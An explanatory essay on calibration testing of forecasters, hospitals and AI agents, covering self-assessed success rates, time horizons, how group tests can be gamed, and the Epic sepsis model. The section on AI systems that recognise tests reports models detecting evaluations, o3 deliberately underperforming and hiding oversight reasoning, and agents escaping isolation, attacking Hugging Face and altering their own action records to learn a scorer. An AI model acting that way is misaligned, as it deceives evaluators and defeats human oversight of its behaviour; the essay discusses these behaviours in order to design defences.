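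The researchers then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, choosing tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models saw how their earlier contracts had turned out. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those offered. Being choosier raised its profits because it could already rank tasks by its chance of success to some degree, although it had not become any better at this.

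Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer jobs. They used 100 software problems from SWE-bench Pro, a collection whose solutions typically change about 100 lines of code across four files. Before, during and after each task, a separate copy of the agent's underlying model estimated the agent's chance of success.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after finishing | AUC before starting | AUC after finishing |
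|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work didn't help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. With 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error, though all three are in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from how hard the problem was.

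Claude's estimates during the work show how a group average can match the true success rate by accident. The average estimate was 37% at the halfway point and 17% three-quarters of the way through. In between, it must have passed through the true rate of 27%, and a tester asking at that moment would have found a perfect match. But the AUC was 0.52 at both points, barely better than guessing. Confidence had fallen by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

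Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs made it less overconfident. GPT's estimates, however, fell by almost the same amount on good and bad solutions, so it was no better at separating them. A standard recalibration reduced the calibration error far more, from 0.42 to 0.01. The error is probably that low partly because the correction was fitted on the same set of tasks, since even perfect forecasts would typically miss by about 4 points on 100 new tasks. Recalibration can't improve how the estimates rank solutions, so the corrected estimates must mostly lie close to 35%. They would match the agent's overall success rate but give little information about whether any one solution is correct.

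Agreement between models did not ensure accuracy either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Newer models also overestimate their success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, from the task description alone, their chance of completing command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. A correction fitted to the easier set would therefore have removed most of the overestimate on the harder one. But both sets contained the same general kind of work, so this is a weak test of whether such a correction works on other tasks.

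### Training an agent on how its tasks end

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied confidence training to a small agent in text-based simulations. At every step, the agent stated its chance of eventually finishing the task, and the reward depended on how well this estimate matched the final outcome of the attempt. In a simulated household, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the form of the reward.

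Most of that improvement came from learning that the agent usually fails, which requires no insight into particular tasks. The agent completed about 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts took more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. Always predicting a 5.7% chance of success would give a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, down from 0.250 before training.

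Training also made the agent's confidence a better guide to success. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Because the agent tried each task several times, Hathidara could tell that it had learned to recognise hopeless tasks but not failing attempts. When some attempts at a task succeeded and others failed, its confidence distinguished them no better than before training. In a second simulation, a text adventure, this also improved somewhat, but only in the first few steps.

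The first skill can help a user decide whether to assign a task, but the user needs the second to decide whether to accept a particular piece of finished work.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

A separate predictor can estimate a model's success without asking the model anything. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built one that describes each question by its demands. They wrote 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge, and incidental sources of difficulty such as length. A language model rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A further number records how hard the answer is to guess.

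The model under test has an ability on each of the same scales, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2. For numerical estimates, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, using the demand ratings and that model's record of right and wrong answers.

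The predictors were tested on three kinds of data, each less like the training data than the last. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions held out of training | AUC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions, from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 |

The predictor did much better than the models' self-assessments in the previous sections, though the comparison is loose because most of the questions were short and none required an agent to work through dozens of steps. The predictor is also clearly better than the usual practice of quoting a model's average score, which can't rank questions (an AUC of 0.5).

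The decline on new benchmarks matters most for users, whose tasks seldom come from the tester's collection. It was largest for reasoning models, whose AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Two rival predictors that used the text of the questions declined more. One of them, a language model trained for the purpose, had done as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a project for comparing such predictors, also found that they did worse, especially in calibration, on a benchmark that differed from their training data.

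Even on familiar tasks, the predictor gives the same estimate to any two questions with the same ratings, so its errors on them can cancel out.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends this kind of prediction to coding agents. It adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. The adapted method links these estimates to features of the agents and tasks, so it can make useful predictions for tasks that no agent has tried and for untested combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. But the features include each task's correct solution, which is available to a benchmark designer but not to a user with an unsolved bug.

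### What a time horizon leaves out

The best-known summary of what AI agents can do is a group measure. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and records which ones each agent completes. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

This has the same form as Medicare's model, with task length in place of the patient's condition. The agent's time horizon is the task length t at which p is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

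METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

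Suppose that it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. A forecast of 50% for every task then matches the total and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who knew each task's own success rate would score 0.083. The difference, 0.167, is grouping loss, so two-thirds of the forecast's error comes from treating different tasks as if they were alike. (The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% success rate would succeed in all six runs more than half the time.)

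Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If each task's success rate depended only on its length, as the curve assumes, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The repeated runs show that an AI agent's success or failure on a given task is often close to settled in advance, a pattern that can't be detected among patients from single outcomes.

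Task length is also less informative at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI systems, so an agent whose horizon has grown from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved only slightly. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve. On families of related tasks that they had left out of the fitting, the curve predicted success better than the line on all 12 of their measures.

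A horizon also depends on the tasks chosen to measure it. In a research note, METR (2026) concludes that the choice of which of its roughly 230 tasks to include affects the estimate more than the method of fitting the curve. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's and the companies' figures could each be accurate for the tasks behind them. This is another instance of the reference-class problem, and a user whose work resembles neither set of tasks has no good reason to adopt either figure.

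### The small-hospital mistake in AI evaluation

Evaluators often want a success rate for one category of task, but some categories have very few tasks. An obvious remedy is shrinkage, which pulls a small category's estimate toward the average across categories, but it carries the same danger as in Medicare's hospital ratings.

Take a model that solves 70% of tasks overall but has solved only one of five in a rare category, such as repairs to programs in an obscure language. An evaluator pulls the category toward the overall average, giving that average as much weight as 20 tasks:

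(1 + 20 × 0.70) / (5 + 20) = 60%

The category's own record cannot show that this is wrong. If the model's true success rate were 60%, it would still solve one or none of five new tasks about 9% of the time.

Now suppose that 40 rare categories have the same record, and the evaluator tries five new tasks in each. The estimates predict 120 successes in 200 tasks, but only 40 occur. The standard error is about 7, so chance can't explain a gap of 80. The raw rate of one in five is unreliable for any single category, but it would have predicted the total exactly. The estimates were too high because shrinkage relies on the assumption that rare categories are like common ones. Rare categories may well be harder, since the model's training data probably included fewer examples of them.

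The remedy is the same as for hospitals. If earlier results show that the model solves about 20% of tasks in rare categories, the evaluator can shrink its estimates for those categories toward 20% instead of 70%. The new estimates would pass the group test, though a pass still wouldn't show which categories are the weakest. Unlike small hospitals, evaluators can also collect more data by writing more tasks. Running the same five tasks again is a poor substitute, because an agent's repeated attempts at a task often end the same way.

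Several published models of AI test results use this kind of shrinkage. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to stabilize estimates for benchmark tasks that have few questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a larger statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 language models on nine benchmarks, and uses the rest of the data to inform estimates for combinations of model and benchmark with few results. It checks the statistical model by comparing data simulated from it with the real data. Such checks can expose a badly wrong formula, but they use the same results that the statistical model was fitted to.

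*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) comes closer to a test on new data. It predicts each result from a model fitted without that result, then averages the predictions for each task. These averages closely match the observed success rates, with an R² above 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). However, the model is still fitted to the other results for the same task, so its predictions already reflect roughly how hard the task is. It's as if Medicare had predicted one patient's outcome using the outcomes of everyone else at her hospital, which is easy when there are many other patients.

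Nguyen and Fithian's test was stricter because it left out whole families of tasks. In one version, they gave every family equal weight so large families couldn't dominate the result. But their scores average over the families, so a model could improve its average score even if its estimates for rare families were still too optimistic. None of these studies appears to have run the Medicare test itself on the categories with the least data.

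The omission could become more harmful as evaluators test less to save money. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a shrinkage method that ends a test once the estimate looks precise enough. In the example above, shrinkage makes the 60% estimate about as precise as one from a test on 25 tasks, although the model has tried only five. An evaluator who stopped there would never collect the results that could show the estimate was wrong.

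## How group tests can be gamed

A forecaster, hospital or AI system that benefits from passing a group test can deliberately get the totals right without making any individual estimate more accurate. This differs from an evaluator stopping a test too early, which is an honest mistake.

Suppose a doctor has given 100 patients a 30% risk of complications, and only 24 have had them. Her estimates may have been right, since chance alone would produce 24 or fewer about 11% of the time. Nine more patients then arrive who are almost certain to have complications. If she tells these nine that their risk is 30% as well, and all nine have complications, her record looks much better:

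| | Honest (nine patients told 99%) | Repaired (nine patients told 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients told 30% | 100 | 109 |
| Complications among them | 24 | 33 |
| Observed frequency | 24% | 30.3% |
| Average calibration error, all 109 patients | 5.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Brier score, all 109 patients | 0.171 | 0.211 |

The false estimates almost eliminate her calibration error, but nine patients who needed a warning don't get one. Her Brier score gets worse because it measures the error in each patient's estimate separately.

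### Calibrated without knowing anything

The doctor had to know which patients were near-certain cases. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can manage with even less knowledge. If she chooses her forecasts partly at random, she can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who knows her method. The opponent has to choose each day's weather before he knows which forecast she will draw. If her forecasts weren't random, he could predict them, make it rain whenever she forecast less than 50%, and keep it dry otherwise.

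A simple version of the procedure, based on a proof Foster published in 1999, uses ten possible forecasts: 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. Each forecast covers a ten-point band, so 25% covers 20% to 30%.

1. Each evening, the forecaster checks how often it has rained after each of the ten forecasts. If one is still unused, or its rain frequency lies within its band, she uses that forecast.
2. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. Such a pair must exist, because the frequency for the 5% forecast can only be too high and the frequency for the 95% forecast can only be too low.
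3. She picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error.

Say her 25% forecasts have had 4 rainy days too many and her 35% forecasts 2 too few, both measured against the 30% boundary between them. She then forecasts 25% with probability 1/3 and 35% with probability 2/3. If it rains, the first error would grow by 0.7 days or the second would shrink by 0.7. Apart from a small constant, the expected change in the sum of her squared errors is

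(1/3) × (2 × 4 × 0.7) − (2/3) × (2 × 2 × 0.7) = 0

If it stays dry, 0.3 replaces 0.7 and the signs reverse, so the terms cancel again. The sum of squared errors therefore grows by at most 1 a day on average, whatever the weather. Even though the forecaster has never looked at the sky, after 10,000 days the rain frequencies should lie no more than about 3 points outside their bands on average.

Calibrated forecasts still have some value. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that people who make the best decision for each calibrated forecast could not have done better in the long run by switching to another action on all the days with a given forecast. But a forecaster who always announced the long-run frequency of rain would offer the same guarantee.

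### Passing any test that an expert would pass

Making the test stricter, such as by checking only the days that follow two days of rain, doesn't in general prevent an ignorant forecaster from passing. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of cases and is very likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. If the test is 95% likely to pass that forecaster, for example, an ignorant forecaster has a randomized strategy that passes at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence of outcomes.

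The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the opponent had to announce his plan first, including any random elements, the forecaster could state the probabilities in the plan and pass 95% of the time. According to the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can randomize does just as well in such a game without hearing the opponent's plan, so the forecaster has a single strategy that will pass 95% of the time against any plan.

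Foster and Vohra point out in their survey *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011) that keeping a test secret doesn't stop a forecaster from gaming it, because she can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. Shmaya showed that forecasters can also game essentially every test that compares forecasts with outcomes as they arrive, even one that never ends.

These theorems show that a strategy for passing exists, but using it may take too much computation. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, devised by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could reliably pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which experts think is probably impossible. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A large AI model that passes a ten-row calibration table fits that description, although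 its complexity alone doesn't show that it is gaming the table.

### Scoring rules and rival forecasters

Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2023), argue that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration alone. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which is lower when the forecasts sort cases into groups with more predictable outcomes. Anyone can get a low calibration score, but a low refinement score requires information about the cases. In Dawid's example of rain every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% has a refinement score of 0.25, while one who is always right has a score of 0.

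The Brier score has no natural pass mark, because the best possible score differs from one group of patients to another. Foster and Vohra therefore consider such scores useful for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one alone.

Comparing two forecasters can expose ignorance that no test of a single forecaster would. Suppose an expert correctly gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, an ignorant rival gives each a 30% chance, and 60 of them occur. Those outcomes are about 220 million times more probable under the expert's forecasts than under the rival's. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used this kind of comparison to design a test that identifies the informed forecaster within a fixed time. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart instead check each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of the two forecasts. Their test, like the reconciliation method of Roth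 and colleagues, relies on the fact that two conflicting forecasts can't both be right.

Both tests assume that one of the forecasters knows the truth. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when none of them does, each can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. The tests also require the forecasters to keep their methods secret from each other. A forecaster who knows her rival's method and the scoring rule faces a known test, so Sandroni's theorem applies again.

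She can also copy a rival's forecasts and correct them. Suppose he says 70% on days when it rains 90% of the time, and 30% on days when it rains 10% of the time. If she sees his forecasts first, she can look up how often it has rained after each of them and announce that frequency instead. Her Brier score will approach 0.09, while his is 0.13. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" and prove that it works for any reference forecaster. Her forecasts are more useful than his, but she gets credit for his knowledge of the weather.

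### Making honesty the best policy

Some of the incentive to misreport probabilities comes from how testers measure calibration. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes her expected error by reporting them. They designed an approximately truthful measure, under which the expected error from honest reporting is within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

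Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, on the familiar measures, a forecaster who replaces all her estimates with their average never increases her measured calibration error and often reduces it. The error often falls because chance errors partly cancel when all the cases share one estimate, whereas dividing the cases among many estimates leaves each estimate's observed frequency more exposed to chance.

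Their own measure divides the cases into two groups, those with estimates below a randomly chosen line and those above it. In each group, it squares the difference between the expected and actual number of events. The final score is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all possible lines and divided by T², where T is the number of cases. If the estimates are honest and the outcomes are independent, the expected score is

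(1/T²) Σ p(1 − p)

wherever the line falls. False estimates can only add to this.

The earlier forecaster gives everyone a 20% risk when half the patients have a 5% risk and half have 35%. In a random sample of T patients, the expected score is 0.1600/T for the constant estimate and 0.1375/T for the true risks, so an informed forecaster has no reason to hide what she knows. But both scores approach zero as T grows, so a forecaster who knows only the average still looks calibrated.

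This measure judges all the estimates as one batch. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that if outcomes arrive between forecasts, no measure can be perfectly truthful and still reliably distinguish calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. After a sufficiently unlucky run of outcomes, an honest forecaster's record looks so bad that a false forecast would improve it.

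However, the measure from Gokul and colleagues can make the benefit of lying negligible. It leaves out errors small enough to be due to chance and adds a small share of the Brier score. Under such a measure, the doctor whose patients had six complications too few would have no error to correct, and her false estimates for the other nine would worsen her score. As the number of cases grows, the most a forecaster can gain by lying falls almost exponentially.

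### Hospitals that choose patients or record more illness

Forecasters can game a test only through their estimates, but a hospital can also change the data. In the earlier profiling example, a hospital had 15 deaths against the 12 expected from the model, a ratio of 1.25. If its staff record more of their patients' illnesses, the expected number might rise to 15 and the ratio would fall to 1.0, even though the same patients died.

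The hospital could also turn patients away. Say the model estimates a 20% risk of death for each of ten patients, but the surgeons can tell from the patients' frailty that the risk is nearer 50%. Refusing all ten removes about five actual deaths but only two expected ones, which again brings the ratio to 1.0. Refusing patients whose risk the model estimates correctly would not help, on average. The hospital therefore has an incentive to avoid patients who are sicker than their records suggest.

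The best-known evidence comes from New York and Pennsylvania, which in the early 1990s began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Recorded congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients are unlikely to have become so much sicker in two years, though some of the increase may have come from correcting earlier under-recording.

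Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*. Of the surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients. These figures come from doctors' own accounts, not from counts of refused patients.

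Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found better results in New York, where deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Extra diagnoses can't explain the larger fall, because the figures were not adjusted for illness, but a shift toward healthier patients could. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided that problem by following elderly people who had heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery. They found that the report cards shifted surgery toward healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. To detect this kind of gaming, a tester has to include the people a hospital could have treated as well as those it did treat.

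### AI systems that recognize a test

An AI system can behave differently during a test only if it can tell the test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 746 sessions and asked which came from evaluations. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Part of this performance may reflect differences in the material, since agents' work made up 44% of the real sessions but 24% of the tests. This clue alone would give an AUC of 0.60. Because the models were asked to identify tests, the results also don't show that they would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

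Some models notice that they are being tested and deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied o3, a 2025 model. During a training stage meant only to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, o3 learned that scoring too well on a set of questions would block its release. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples after that training stage and in 10.8% by the time of release.

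Further training can also make such reasoning harder to see. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the same two points, and reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write such thoughts down.

These studies did not examine calibration records, but deliberate failure would be an effective way to game them. An agent that predicts its own success controls both the forecast and the outcome. If it gives each of 100 tasks a 30% chance of success but can complete 60, it can fail 30 of those 60 on purpose and appear perfectly calibrated.

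AI agents might go to great lengths to learn how a test works. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

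Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by accident. They looked for a general way to get the scorer to pass them anyway, and some risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the other agents. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. This figure is approximate because METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

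The incident undermines two assumptions behind group tests. The first is that cases are independent. The usual margins of error depend on this, but it is false if hundreds of agents share what they learn. The second is that the recorded outcomes are the real ones.

### When the forecaster knows the groups

Gaming is much easier for someone who knows which groups a tester will check. In the invented test of AI triage tools, Tool A gave recently discharged patients an average risk of 8%, but 12% needed emergency treatment. If the tool's maker had known the testers would check this group, it could have added four percentage points to each of these patients' estimates and passed.

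That change might even improve the estimates, since multicalibration makes the same kind of correction. But it would make a pass weaker evidence about untested groups. If the maker doesn't know which groups will be tested, there is no particular reason to expect the tool to do better on them than on similar untested groups, so a pass is some evidence about both. Once the maker has adjusted the tool for recently discharged patients, a pass for them is little evidence that its estimates are right for patients who have just changed medication.

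### Which defences work

The most effective defence against a dishonest forecaster is to collect all the estimates before any outcomes are known. The doctor's repair and Foster and Vohra's procedure both fail without earlier results to react to. Sandroni's guarantee no longer holds either, because a forecaster who doesn't know the death rate and has to submit 1,000 estimates at once can't match the total both if 10% of patients die and if 50% do. A forecaster who knows the death rate in each group can still pass by giving that rate to every member.

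Group tests are harder to game if the testers choose the groups after the estimates are fixed. They should also choose them before anyone sees the outcomes, because otherwise they could always find a group that makes a forecaster look bad. They could pick groups at random from a long list, or use the cases where the estimates differ most from those of a rival model, as in reconciliation. Neither method can distinguish between patients whose records look the same.

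Hidden cases prevent an AI system from learning the answers in advance, but the system may still recognize that it is being tested. To prevent this, artificial cases would have to be indistinguishable from ordinary work, which the results of Li and colleagues suggest is difficult. It is safer to save the estimates a system gives in ordinary use and check them later, because the test cases are then real. This works for predictions about people's outcomes if nobody acts on the estimates in the meantime. It is less useful for an agent's claims about its own work, because someone has to determine whether each real task succeeded.

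The party under test should not do the scoring or keep the records. NIST, the US standards agency, says that the scoring of an AI evaluation must resist gaming or subversion by the models being evaluated. At a minimum, this means keeping the scorer and the records where the models can't access them. When hospitals are judged on their death rates, independent death records prevent false reports of survival, and counting deaths within 30 days wherever they occur removes the benefit of discharging dying patients. But the hospital still records the diagnoses used to calculate its expected deaths, so auditors need to check those against patients' charts.

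Independent records don't reveal gaming when the party under test changes the actual outcomes. If a hospital refuses frail patients, an accurate register will show fewer deaths there, so detecting the gaming requires data on the patients who were refused. An accurate scorer will likewise record a failure when an agent fails on purpose. Detecting this requires evidence that the agent could have succeeded, such as its results on the same task when it has nothing to gain by failing.

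## What use in the field shows that held-out tests miss

A model can pass its developer's tests, even when nobody has gamed them, and still perform poorly in use. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

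*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its alerts also rarely added to what doctors already knew, since only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

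Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two groups measured different things. Held-out records from Epic's three health systems could not have exposed this problem if sepsis was defined the same way in them.

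Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would cut false alarms but miss more cases, and it wouldn't change the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

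In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
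| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the outside results were at least roughly as good as Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

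The comparison may make version 2 look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt doctors to order them. During the study, version 2 sent live alerts while version 1 ran silently, so only version 2 could have raised its own count of correct predictions this way. Wong and colleagues think any such effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

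### Predictions that change the outcome

An effective alert can make its model look worse. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of sepsis, another 100 have a 10% risk, and the model separates the two groups perfectly, which gives it an AUC of 0.70. Staff then treat the high-risk patients early and reduce their risk to 10%. This prevents 30 cases, but the AUC falls to 0.50, the same as random guessing.

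A pessimistic forecast can help bring about the outcome it predicts if it leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and continues radiotherapy only for patients with better forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

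The paper gives no figures for this example, so the ones below are invented.

| | Six-month survival when everyone has radiotherapy (also the model's forecast) | Six-month survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% (still treated) |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% (no longer treated) |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

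Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved. A calibration test would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40 survivors among the patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 survived. But models that lose calibration are often refitted on recent data. The refitted model would forecast 20% survival for these patients, and that forecast would stay correct each year because the hospital would keep denying them treatment.

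van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for this simple setting, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. If a model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then using it has made no difference to either group's outcomes. A pass on both occasions therefore means the model was useless for choosing treatment. With more kinds of patient, a pass could also hide benefits and harms that cancel among people with the same forecast.

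A rise or fall in AUC does not by itself show whether a model has helped. In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUC like Michigan's could partly reflect successful treatment. That is possible in principle, but the different definition of sepsis is a more direct explanation of Michigan's result.

Doctors face the same problem when they make predictions without software. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of it. The patients die, and nobody can find out whether the predictions were mistaken. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a slower version involving ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. If a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival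 is below 10%, it won't notice when better machines would have raised that chance.

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. This tests whether using the model helps patients on average, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

### When decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees

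A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases him. A bank sees repayments only from people it lends to, and a hospital gets a final diagnosis only for patients it tests. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

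*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data estimates risk only for people whom a judge had already considered safe enough to release, a narrower group than its users think.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. The judges notice things in court that the files leave out, and release 600 of the defendants, of whom 10% reoffend. Of the 400 they detain, 40% would have reoffended if released. A model trained on the released defendants gives everyone with this file a 10% risk, and new data on released defendants show the same 10% rate. If the court then relies on the model and releases all 1,000 defendants, 22% of them (220) reoffend.

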